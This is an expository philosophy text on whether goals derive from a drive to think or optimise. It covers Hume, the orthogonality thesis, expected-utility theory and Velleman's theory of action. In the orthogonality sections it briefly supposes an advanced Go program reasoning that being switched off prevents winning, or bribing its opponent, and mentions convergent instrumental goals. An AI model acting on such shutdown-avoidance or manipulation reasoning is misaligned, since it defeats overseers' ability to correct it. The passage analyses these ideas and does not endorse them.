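# Whether an agent's goals can be derived from a more basic drive to think or optimise

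## What would it mean to derive goals from a drive to think or to optimise?

Philosophers of mind and action disagree about where an agent's goals come from. An agent, in their sense, is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a machine. Many hold that an agent uses thinking to work out how to get what it wants, but that the wants themselves come from elsewhere, such as evolution, upbringing or a designer. Others hold that goals come from a more basic drive to understand the world, to predict it, to overcome resistance or to become more intelligent. If they are right, we can infer a little about what something wants just from the fact that it thinks.

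Much of the disagreement turns on what "goal", "drive" and "derive" mean, and an ordinary case helps to pull the meanings apart.

### One morning run

A man who goes running might say that he runs to stay healthy, and that he wants to stay healthy because illness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a further reason. The philosopher David Hume used nearly the same chain of reasons in the eighteenth century, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, and thought that everyone's reasons end somewhere like this.

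Each link joins a desire to a belief. The man wants health and believes that running will keep him healthy, so he wants to run. Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains by comparing beliefs to statements and desires to commands. A statement is wrong if it does not match the world, while a command is fulfilled when somebody changes the world to match it. Donald Davidson based a theory of reasons on the pairing of desire and belief, and Esterhazy's *Reasons for Action* (2013) takes his theory as the standard version. On this theory, an agent's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. "Want" is meant here in the weak sense in which people want to go to the dentist.

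*Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) criticises the theory, arguing that someone who sells a car to save money acts for the sake of the saving, and that wanting to sell is no part of the reason. This seems a fair point about what to call a "reason", but it doesn't change the chain, since one can still ask what the money is for.

The runner's health is at least partly an instrumental goal, which means he wants it because it helps bring about something else he wants. Freedom from pain is a final goal (some writers say "terminal goal"), something he wants for its own sake. One way to tell the two apart is to change a belief and see which wants remain. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed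 the supermarket's stock. The person no longer wants to take the keys but still wants chocolate. A goal can also be of both kinds, since the man may run for his health and also love running.

### Why the chain seems to need an end

Hume thought it impossible for one thing always to be the reason for wanting another. Aristotle had argued much the same two thousand years earlier in *Nicomachean Ethics*, concluding that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and vain". Both thought that an instrumental goal motivates us only because of the further goal it serves, so if every goal were instrumental, none would motivate us. Arranging the goals in a circle does not obviously help. A man who wants health only in order to work, work only for the money, and money only to pay his doctor seems to have no reason to begin.

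That regress concerns motivation, or what an agent in fact wants things for. A similar one concerns justification, or whether the things are worth wanting. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, illustrates it with a ladder. A ladder should have sides because the rungs need something to hold them, and it should have rungs because people have to climb it. The only answer to why people should be able to climb it is that this is what a ladder is for. Some philosophers hope to stop the questions about human action in the same way, by finding out what action itself is for. Others think justification needs no such endpoint. Sharon Street, whose view Katsafanas (2018) describes in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, holds that people justify each value by appeal to their other values, and that nothing further justifies the whole set.

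Some actions have no chain of reasons behind them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accepted that a person may do something and, when asked why, sincerely answer "no reason". She denied that all action could be like this, as Millgram (2026) points out in *The Intention of Intention*.

Suppose, though, that every chain does stop somewhere. It does not follow that they all stop at the same place. Anscombe, in *Intention*, accused Aristotle of missing this when he argued for a single final end. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, brings out the mistake with a homely parallel: every father has a child, but there is no one child whom all fathers have. In symbols, let P(x, y) mean that someone pursues x for the sake of y, so that P(y, y) means pursuing y for its own sake. Then

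∀x ∃y [P(x, y) ∧ P(y, y)]

puts some final goal at the end of each chain, while

∃y ∀x [P(x, y) ∧ P(y, y)]

puts one and the same final goal at the end of all of them. The upper formula does not entail the lower. Green thinks that Aristotle's opening sentence, at least, is innocent, because "the good" there may name something general that many different ends share, as red and blue are both colours. Aristotle himself went on to allow that there might be several final ends.

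Whatever the verdict on Aristotle, the regress gives no evidence of a basic drive to think. The runner's chain stops at pain, and his neighbour's may stop at her children's welfare. Anyone who claims that a drive to think underlies both needs a separate argument.

### How a goal can be final and still come from somewhere

A drive is a lasting source of motivation that can produce many particular wants over time. Katsafanas, following Friedrich Nietzsche, distinguishes a drive's aim, which is a characteristic kind of activity, from its object, which is whatever that activity is directed at on a given occasion. Hunger's aim is eating, and its object today may be soup. Finishing the soup does not end the drive, which will have another object tomorrow. A drive can therefore explain why an agent has the reasons it has without being the final reason in the chain.

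Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, has a good reply to the objection that a goal derived from a drive is only a means of satisfying that drive, and so not final. He describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

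Schmidtz's argument rests on the difference between a reason for choosing a goal and a reason for pursuing it. If Kate had gone into surgery only for prestige, she would lose her reason to pursue it once she stopped caring about prestige. Her wish to find a career, by contrast, is satisfied once she has one, and she continues to pursue surgery without it. Schmidtz grants that whether people's reasons actually shift in this way is an empirical question. But the example shows that a goal can be both derived and final, which any derivation of final goals requires.

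### Thinking and optimising

A drive to think already gives an agent a cognitive aim, whether to understand, explain, predict or learn. If an agent with only this drive faces two boxes and has thoroughly searched one, it has a reason to open the other. It needs no further goal to make that choice, though the drive may give it no preference about what to do with the contents.

A drive to optimise would be a drive to do better, or to become more capable, before there is any particular thing to do better at. It is much less clear that this makes sense. Decision theorists describe an optimising agent with a rule for scoring actions:

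EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome o by its utility U(o) and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total, or expected utility. Suppose a runner has a 90% chance of good health if he runs and a 60% chance if he stays in bed. If health has utility 1 and illness 0, running scores 0.9 and bed scores 0.6, so he runs. If the utilities are swapped, running scores 0.1 and bed scores 0.4, so he stays in bed. He follows the same rule and optimises equally well in both cases. His choice changes only because U, the objective, changes, and the rule does not supply U. Yudkowsky writes that choosing the highest expected utility "doesn't say anything whatsoever about where it steers the future".

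*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes a view on which an agent has one ultimate end, maximum utility, and even its particular final ends are means to it. This doesn't show how to derive goals from optimising, on either of two meanings of "utility". If utility is only a score for how well an outcome meets the agent's goals, the agent must already have goals before it can maximise utility. If utility means happiness, the agent does have something to aim at, but the drive to optimise adds nothing to that goal.

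The case for a drive to optimise is better, and it comes from ordinary life. Schmidtz observes that people want to be good at what they do and do not seem to have chosen to want it. He quotes the classicist Sarah Broadie's remark that people set up trivial ends for the satisfaction of achieving them correctly. For example, someone might take up juggling just to get good at something. The wish to do well then gives them a goal, although they could as easily have chosen chess. A drive for greater intelligence probably falls between a drive to think and a drive to optimise. Its target is more definite than "do better", but what counts as more intelligence may depend on which tasks one has in mind.

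### Five senses of "derive"

Writers who say that goals depend on a more basic drive can mean quite different things by it.

- A constitutive derivation makes the drive part of what acting is, so that nothing counts as acting without it. Example: if acting requires trying to understand what one is doing, a woman who walks to the kitchen for coffee is already trying to make sense of herself.
- A reductive derivation identifies wanting with a form of predicting or believing. Example: to want tea is to predict that one will soon be drinking tea.
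- A developmental derivation has the drive produce goals over the course of a life. Example: a girl takes radios apart out of curiosity and grows into an engineer who cares about good radios for their own sake.
- A selective derivation lets agents start with any goals at all, but only those with the drive last. Example: after a century of competition, the only trading houses left are the ones that never stopped learning.
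- A justificatory derivation has the drive give agents reasons to have goals. Example: a retired teacher who wants to keep her mind at work has a reason to take up Greek.

The constitutive sense is the least familiar of these, and Katsafanas explains it through chess. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't aim at checkmate, or at least at a draw, is not playing chess. A kind of activity has a constitutive aim if every instance of it has that aim, and having the aim is part of what makes something an instance. Constitutivists are philosophers who look for such an aim in action as a whole and try to derive reasons from it.

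The claim that goals derive from a drive can be true in one sense and false in another. Curiosity might lie behind most of what an adult cares about even though many actions involve no curiosity. The developmental claim would then be true and the constitutive one false. A selective claim can be true even if the drive gives nobody a reason to do anything, because a goal's survival does not justify it.

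### Three tests

Three questions apply to every derivation in the chapters that follow.

1. Does every agent have the drive?
2. Does the drive settle which goals the agent has?
3. Could the goals exist without it?

These questions don't apply equally to the five senses. A single clear case of action without the drive would refute a constitutive claim, but if a selective claim is true, we should expect many such cases early on and few later. The third question poses the greatest problem for reductive claims. If wanting just is predicting, a creature that predicts nothing can't want anything. For a justificatory claim, the question becomes whether an agent that lacked the drive could have good reason to keep its goals.

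The first two tests are also hard to pass together. Katsafanas shows why with the example of driving. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, it follows easily that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes the laws. Very little follows from the far more plausible definition of driving as operating a vehicle. Likewise, a drive general enough for every agent to have may be too general to favour one goal over another, and a drive with more specific content may be missing from many agents.

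One can also pass the first test by stipulation. People sometimes play chess to lose, and Katsafanas replies that they are playing a variant, or a more complex version, of the game. That is reasonable enough for chess, but the same kind of reply can defend almost any supposed aim of action, because whoever lacks the aim can be ruled out as not really acting. The test is informative only if we can identify agents independently of whether they have the aim.

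Several thinkers make more than one of these claims. David Velleman starts from an aim of self-understanding, and Katsafanas, building on Nietzsche, starts from an aim of overcoming resistance. Both derivations are constitutive and justificatory. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others who work on active inference, a theory of the brain as a predicting organ, reduce wanting to predicting. The reduction of wanting to believing that something is good may go back to Socrates. Schmidtz's account of Kate is developmental and also justificatory, since he means it to show how a final goal can be a rational choice. *The Paradox of the End* is justificatory in a more radical way, because it locates the value of an end in the direction the end gives to people's efforts. Nick Land, who argues for a "will to think" that yields to no other value, makes a selective claim, among others. Hume is on the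 opposing side, as are defenders of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

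## Why think that goals are independent of thought?

The best-known case for independence comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He was arguing against a traditional view that people are virtuous when their reason overcomes their passions. By "passions" he meant all desires and emotions.

### Hume on reason and the passions

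Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" because he thought it could neither move anyone to act by itself nor oppose a passion. Some reasoning works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, but a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. The rest discovers causes and effects, which we wouldn't care about if we were indifferent to both. When we learn by reasoning that one thing causes another that we already want or fear, our desire or aversion spreads to the cause. Hume adds that only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back, and reason can't supply one if it can't move us to act by itself.

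Hume also argues that reason can't contradict a passion, because a passion can't be false. A belief is false when it fails to match what it represents, but a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry is just a condition that someone is in, like being thirsty or more than five foot high. Hume allows that we call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when I long for a fruit that I wrongly think delicious, or when we choose means that won't work. Even then he blames the belief. On his view, someone who makes neither mistake can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason.

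Hume says that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. This is his reply to the objection that reason often seems to move people, for example when they coolly give up a pleasure for their health. He could say the same about a drive to think. Later in the *Treatise* he counts curiosity, or the love of truth, among the passions. On his view a person may well have a drive to think, but it is one passion among many, and people can reason in the service of the others without it.

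The argument about truth is the weaker of the two. Anger is usually anger at someone, and a desire for soup is about soup.

### The argument from direction of fit

Later followers of Hume can grant that desires are about things, because they can appeal instead to the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, uses the difference to argue that no belief is a motive:

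1. A motive is a state of mind that consists in having a goal.
2. If the world doesn't match the content of such a state, that is a ground for changing the world and not the state.
3. If the world doesn't match a belief, that is a ground for changing the belief.
4. So having a belief is never the same as having a goal, and beliefs are not motives.

For example, a man who finds no milk in the fridge should drop any belief that there is some, but if he wants milk there, he has a reason to go to the shop.

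Smith himself insists that this argument has a limited conclusion. It shows that wanting differs from believing, but not that any want could sit alongside any set of beliefs. Beliefs might still give rise to desires, much as premises lead someone to a conclusion without being a motive for drawing it. Or perhaps every fully rational being has certain desires, such as a desire to satisfy other people's desires. Smith discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who realises that his heel is on a man's gouty toe and at once wants to move it. The realisation may have produced the desire by itself, or he may already have wanted not to hurt people. Smith doubts that our ordinary ways of explaining desires can settle which is true.

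The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger principle, that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. That would come much closer to making goals independent of thought, but direction of fit doesn't establish the principle.

Smith also thinks that Hume overlooked a requirement that reason places on desires. Suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, yet has no wish to buy it. He is irrational even if all his beliefs are true. But the requirement applies to him only because he already wants a Picasso, and it has no bearing on whether he should want one.

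It is hard to say what direction of fit amounts to. In other work Smith explains desires as dispositions to act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. The 1988 argument avoids this problem because it appeals to what a person has grounds to change. But one can then ask why a belief that something is good is not a ground for changing the world, and some philosophers hold that to want something is to believe it good.

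### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the question from human motivation to possible minds in general. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less every point on the graph is a possible agent, so a brilliant machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

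The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay in defence of the thesis, also excludes goals so complex that holding them would cripple the agent. These exceptions do little to weaken the main idea. More importantly, Bostrom is talking about logical possibility, and doesn't suggest that it would be easy to build an agent with whatever goal one likes.

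Bostrom thinks that Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any such belief. It might be extremely intelligent yet never acquire such beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom handles irrational goals in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still plan superbly, which is all he means by "intelligence". He also argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might be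 unable to understand them. This last reply depends heavily on the narrow definition of intelligence. Most people would say that a mind is less intelligent to the extent that it can't understand something important that other minds can.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that the only difficulty in building it is working out how to achieve the goal. He supports this by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips should be able to plan at least as well. The argument doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve for any fee, such as making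 the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The strong form could be false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and the blind spot also made it a worse planner. People working for the aliens' money would then outdo it. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the mathematical designs for ideal agents, which work with any utility function. But those designs need enormous computing power, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that could exist. He reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals would survive reflection in powerful agents with limited computing.

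Yudkowsky argues that an agent without curiosity could still have reason to study electromagnetism, and so needn't lose out to curious agents. If we can see that the research would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip-maker can see it too, and will do the research for that reason. If he is right, an agent can think hard and well without wanting to think for its own sake. The argument is strongest for agents that can estimate in advance what research is worth. A child can't do that, and curiosity may have evolved to make up for it.

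Even the strong form is only a claim about which agents are possible. If it is true, it refutes any constitutive derivation in which thinking settles an agent's final goals. But curiosity could still be the actual source of most human goals, and competition could eliminate agents that lack curiosity.

### What the mathematics of choice leaves open

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, and published the result in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Let A ≽ B mean that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B. In the usual modern version there are four conditions:

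- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then the agent likes some mixture of A and C exactly as much as B.
- Substitution (usually called "independence"): A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any lottery C and any probability p above zero.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a function U on outcomes such that

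A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU is expected utility, as before. The preferences fix U except for its zero point and its unit, which we can choose freely, as we can with a temperature scale.

These conditions rule out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring soup to bread, bread to cheese and cheese to soup. But they concern only how preferences fit together. Suppose we reverse an agent's preferences, so that it now likes B at least as much as A wherever it used to like A at least as much as B. The reversed preferences still meet all four conditions, and −U represents them. So no argument from these conditions alone can favour a goal over its exact opposite.

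For example, a football manager with one substitution left forecasts the result for each of his options and picks the one with the highest expected utility. His utility function U is the usual league points: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

| Option | Win | Draw | Loss | Score with U | Score with −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring on a striker | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Bring on a midfielder | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
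| Leave an injured defender on | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

With U, he brings on the striker. If a betting syndicate has paid him to do as badly as possible, he uses −U instead, which reverses the whole ranking. He makes the same forecasts and does the same sums, but he leaves the injured man on, because −0.6 is the highest number in the last column. An observer who watched only his forecasting could not tell whether he was using U or −U.

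In a longer game, the two managers would also have to forecast their own later decisions, which would differ, but they would still know the same things about football. A comment in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* uses a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that applies here: chess and suicide chess have nearly the same rules but opposite goals, and a player can't learn from the rules which goal to have.

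### Optimise what?

This is a problem for the idea of a bare drive to optimise. Suppose the manager wants to optimise but doesn't care about winning, losing or anything else. If every result has the same value for him, his three options tie. Each option is also the best by some standard. Bringing on the midfielder, for example, is best for a manager who loves draws. So whatever he does, he will have optimised something, and we can't predict what he will do from his drive to optimise alone.

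The best reply is that someone can optimise before knowing the objective. Imagine that the manager has a sealed envelope from the club's owner containing an instruction either to win or to lose, and that he thinks the two equally likely. If he acts without opening it, every option scores zero on average, because U and −U cancel out. If he opens it, he can expect ½ × 1.8 + ½ × (−0.6) = 0.6. So even before he has settled on an objective, he has a reason to open the envelope, and until then to keep the striker warm and the injured man on the pitch. Agents with known but different goals may also have reasons to make similar preparations, which Bostrom calls convergent instrumental goals.

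But the reply works only because there is an envelope. If there is no message, and nothing else makes one objective the right one, the manager has nothing to find out and his options are tied again. A drive to optimise can therefore guide an agent that already has some standard for choosing objectives, but it can't supply that standard. Philosophers who reject independence need another source for it, perhaps intelligence itself.

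### Is the notion of intelligence too narrow?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental intelligence", the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They doubt it for "general intelligence", the full range of human cognitive abilities, including reflection on goals. They are criticising an argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence, which they think uses "intelligence" in both senses, but the distinction matters for any agent. An adult playing chess with a small child may step back, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, whereas a foot soldier just carries out orders.

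They then imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Defenders of the thesis readily suppose this program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Allowing it one kind of thought and not the other seems arbitrary.

Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese, because the claim is false. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", then it is also false that some things are more important than winning at Go, and a clever program would reject that claim for the same reason. The program can consider whether its goal is a good one, but its only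 criterion is the goal itself. An agent that wants paperclips would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be the goal it already has.

Häggström allows exceptions. He imagines a more powerful machine that promises the paperclip-maker 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees to care about ecosystems instead, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip-maker refuses. The paperclip-maker would agree, and would thereby change its final goal through reasoning that served the old goal throughout.

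Müller and Cannon could reply that "better" doesn't mean "better for what I happen to want". If there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover, and that motivate whoever discovers them, then general intelligence would constrain goals. Häggström is sceptical about such truths, but he concedes that his answer becomes somewhat circular here, because it assumes that stable final goals of any kind are possible. He also mentions a middle position, that reflective agents would end up with one of several goals. Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" likewise holds that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it.

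The human evidence doesn't help Müller and Cannon as much as they suggest. They say, plausibly, that a person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and give it up. But such a person would presumably also get bored and lonely, and Hume would say that the person stopped because of boredom and loneliness. To refute him, we would need someone who gave up counting even though it frustrated none of their other wants.

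### Could an intelligent agent revise its final goals?

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, challenges the assumption that a rational agent never changes its final goal. The usual argument for this assumption is that an agent is less likely to achieve its current goal if it adopts a different one. Totschnig thinks this argument wrongly treats an agent's goals as separate from its understanding of the world.

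He first argues that what an agent takes its goal to mean depends on what it believes. Suppose someone today inherited an instruction to collect as much phlogiston as possible. Chemists once thought burning things gave off this substance, but it doesn't exist. She would have to decide whether to give up or to do what the writers would have wanted had they known modern chemistry. More exact wording doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. This seems right, and it means that learning can change what an agent does in pursuit of a goal even if the wording stays the same. But learning doesn't give her something new to care about, since both of her options are attempts to be faithful to the old instruction.

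Totschnig's bolder claim is that a generally intelligent agent would know that goals need a justification. It would adopt a goal only if the goal served some value it recognised, so on his account the agent's values ultimately control its changes of goal. Many people change goals in this way, as when someone leaves politics because she has come to think that her family matters more. But a value that an agent holds for its own sake, and by which it judges its goals, is itself a final goal in the sense used here. We can then ask where that value came from, and whether an equally intelligent agent could have had a different one. Totschnig may be right that agents can outgrow the goals that others give them, but he hasn't shown that their intelligence would determine what they care about afterwards.

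### Does specifying a goal already take reasoning about ends?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) starts from goals that are too vague to act on. He asks what would count as a paperclip for a machine whose goal is to have as many as possible. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, or one that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper? Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

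It seems impossible for an agent to learn its final goal, for a reason that Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the agent corrects the goal by some standard, then that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Yet people seem to learn what they want all the time. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value warm company over money, and we think he has improved. He did more than find a better means to happiness, which he may always have wanted, because "happiness" was far too vague to tell him what to do. Making it specific was a way of deciding what his end was.

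Petersen replies that an agent can fill in a goal using the standard of coherence, which has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. If a goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, the agent has to repair it. If the goal is to make clips from a substance that the agent believes doesn't exist, the agent has to change that goal too. Coherence would then take the place of the owner's message in the envelope.

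Petersen is surely right that this sort of thinking does more than find means, and of the three problems it is the most serious for a sharp line between thought and goals. But opposite goals can be equally coherent, so an agent can't choose between them on coherence alone. The bribed manager's preferences are as coherent as the honest one's, and Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

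Petersen therefore adds that a machine that can copy itself would see no sharp line between its own future goals and those of its copies, or between its goals and those of the people who made it. It would then look for coherence among everybody's goals, which he thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is. The extension to its makers is the weakest step, because a machine could know exactly what its makers wanted, and that it exists because they wanted it, and still not want the same thing. Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to need no learning, such as making objects of one exact alloy and shape. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

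Making an agent's goals coherent also requires some goals to start from. In Dickens's story, Scrooge had once loved his sister and his fiancée, and he weeps when the Ghost of Christmas Past shows him his lonely childhood. A Scrooge who had never cared about anyone could have made his goals fully coherent by becoming a more consistent miser.

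## Does acting require a drive to understand what one is doing?

David Velleman thinks nobody can act, in the full sense, without aiming to understand what they are doing. If he is right, Hume was wrong to treat the wish to understand as one passion among many, because aiming to understand one's own actions is part of being an agent.

Velleman starts from much the same difficulty as the football manager who wants to optimise but has no objective. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), he argues that someone who deliberates only to find "the best thing to do" is like a hunter who knows only that he is after "the quarry". The hunter needs to know whether he is after deer or rabbits, and deliberation likewise needs a more definite aim. Velleman looks for an aim that every agent has, whatever else they want.

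### Finding the agent

On the standard theory, a movement is an action if a desire and a belief together cause it. Velleman noticed that this account seems to leave out the agent. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, taking offence at a few remarks, and ending up in a shouting match. Later he realises that he had wanted for weeks to end the friendship, and that shouting was his means of ending it. A desire and a belief caused what he did, but he could fairly attribute his words to his resentment rather than to himself. Velleman's problem is "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", a phrase that *Agency and Alienation* quotes.

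The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that we take part in an action when we want the desire behind it to move us. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. But he could feel just as alienated from his wish to resist if he thought of it as his parents' voice in his head. Velleman concluded that some motive must play the agent's role, and that it must be one the agent can't step back from. Assessing a motive is itself something an agent does, so this motive would have to be at work in the assessment too. His candidate is the desire to do what makes sense to oneself.

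*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for an agent among her mental states and argues that we should look for her in the world she inhabits. That may be right, but people could still have a drive to understand what they are doing, and Velleman has another argument for it.

Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you have fully realised that it is falling. Later an older child picks up a glass and tells you to catch it. Both times, your hand moves in the same way and the goal is to save the glass. Velleman thinks that only the second catch is a "full-blooded" action, because you consciously direct your hand only in that case. He compares full-blooded action to a job that staff do under a manager's direction.

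### From self-knowledge to a drive

Katsafanas breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. People who act intentionally know what they are doing, and know it without observing themselves.
2. The best explanation is that they want to know what they are doing, and get this knowledge by forming expectations about their own behaviour and then fulfilling them.
3. So this desire is among the causes of every action, and is part of what makes behaviour an action.
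4. So action has a constitutive aim, which is to know what one is doing.
5. Having an aim gives someone a reason to do what achieves it, so every agent has a reason to do what they will understand.

Steps 1 to 4 concern whether the drive exists and only step 5 concerns reasons, so someone could accept the first four steps and reject the fifth.

Velleman's argument starts from Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. A man walking to his office, for example, knows where he is going without watching his feet or examining his motives. Davidson's well-known counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. Velleman can reply that the man at least knows he is pressing hard to make copies, and that the argument requires little more than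 this.

Step 2 depends on there being two ways to end up with a true belief. Usually we fit the belief to the facts, as when we look out of the window and see rain. But someone can also accept that she will get up at seven, and then get up because she has accepted it. Velleman calls this "directive" knowledge. It is still a belief rather than a wish, since she regards it as true and it can turn out false. In keeping with Hume's view of motivation, the belief moves her only because she also wants to know what she is doing.

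When the older child throws the glass, you want to save it, but Velleman thinks that your desire to know what you are doing holds you back at first, because you don't yet know what you will do. Once you accept that you will reach out, the same desire pushes you to do it, because that makes your expectation come true, and it reinforces your desire to save the glass. In the reflexive catch, you had no time for any of this and learned what your hand was doing by seeing it.

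This can't be a conscious train of thought, because people couldn't catch anything if it were. Velleman answers that the aim may belong to the mechanisms of the mind and not to the person's list of goals. He compares this to belief, which he thinks differs from a daydream because it aims at the truth. Eyesight and memory may supply that aim even in someone who doesn't much care whether his beliefs are true.

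In 1996 Velleman described the aim of action as conscious control of one's behaviour, or "autonomy". In *How We Get Along* (2009) the aim is self-understanding, and an action makes sense if the agent can explain it by his motives, habits and other traits. The later aim is more demanding, because a man may know that he is shouting without knowing why.

### A cup of coffee

Katsafanas illustrates the drive with someone who wants coffee. If he walked to the kitchen and fetched a cup, he would know what he was doing, but if he poured the whole pot down the sink, he wouldn't. So a desire to know what he is doing inclines him to fetch the coffee.

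The example works only with the more demanding aim. A man who expects to pour the coffee away, and does, knows what he is doing but lacks an explanation for it. If he were trying to give up caffeine, pouring it away would make sense, and the drive would favour that instead.

The drive can decide between desires of similar strength, but it can't do much for an action that nothing else favours. Suppose that the man's desire for coffee and his desire to carry on working each have a strength of 5, that he has no desire to empty the pot, and that the drive adds 2 to whichever action he expects to perform. If he expects to fetch coffee, that beats working by 7 to 5, and if he expects to work, working wins by the same margin. If he somehow came to expect to empty the pot, that action would have a strength of only 2, and he would do something else.

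The drive to understand what one is doing can also make a person's desires more consistent over time. A woman who thinks of herself as a vegetarian will find it hard to make sense of ordering a steak, so the drive supports her wish to keep to her diet over a passing appetite for meat.

*Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* (Clark, 2014) quotes a passage in which Velleman compares self-understanding to efficiency. Nobody can pursue efficiency alone, because there has to be a job to do efficiently. And a person who washes up efficiently isn't doing it for the sake of efficiency. In the same way, a man who fetches coffee does it because he wants coffee, though he also aims to do it in a way that makes sense to him.

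However, the drive changes what counts as his reason. The standard theory includes his desire for coffee in his reason, whereas for Velleman the reason is the man's awareness that he wants coffee and that there is some in the kitchen, because this awareness lets him understand the trip. The desire still moves his legs, as it might in someone who wandered to the kitchen without noticing.

### Does the drive ever supply a final goal?

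The best case for a positive answer comes from Velleman's work on self-image. He argues in *Self to Self* (2020) that thinking of oneself as shy, interested in jazz or aspiring to cure cancer can help make it true. A student with a vague liking for biology, for example, might begin to think of herself as a future cancer researcher. She acts like one because doing so now makes sense to her, and after some years she wants to cure cancer for its own sake. Like Kate, who became a surgeon because she wanted to settle on a career, she has acquired a real final goal, and her drive to understand what she is doing helped produce it.

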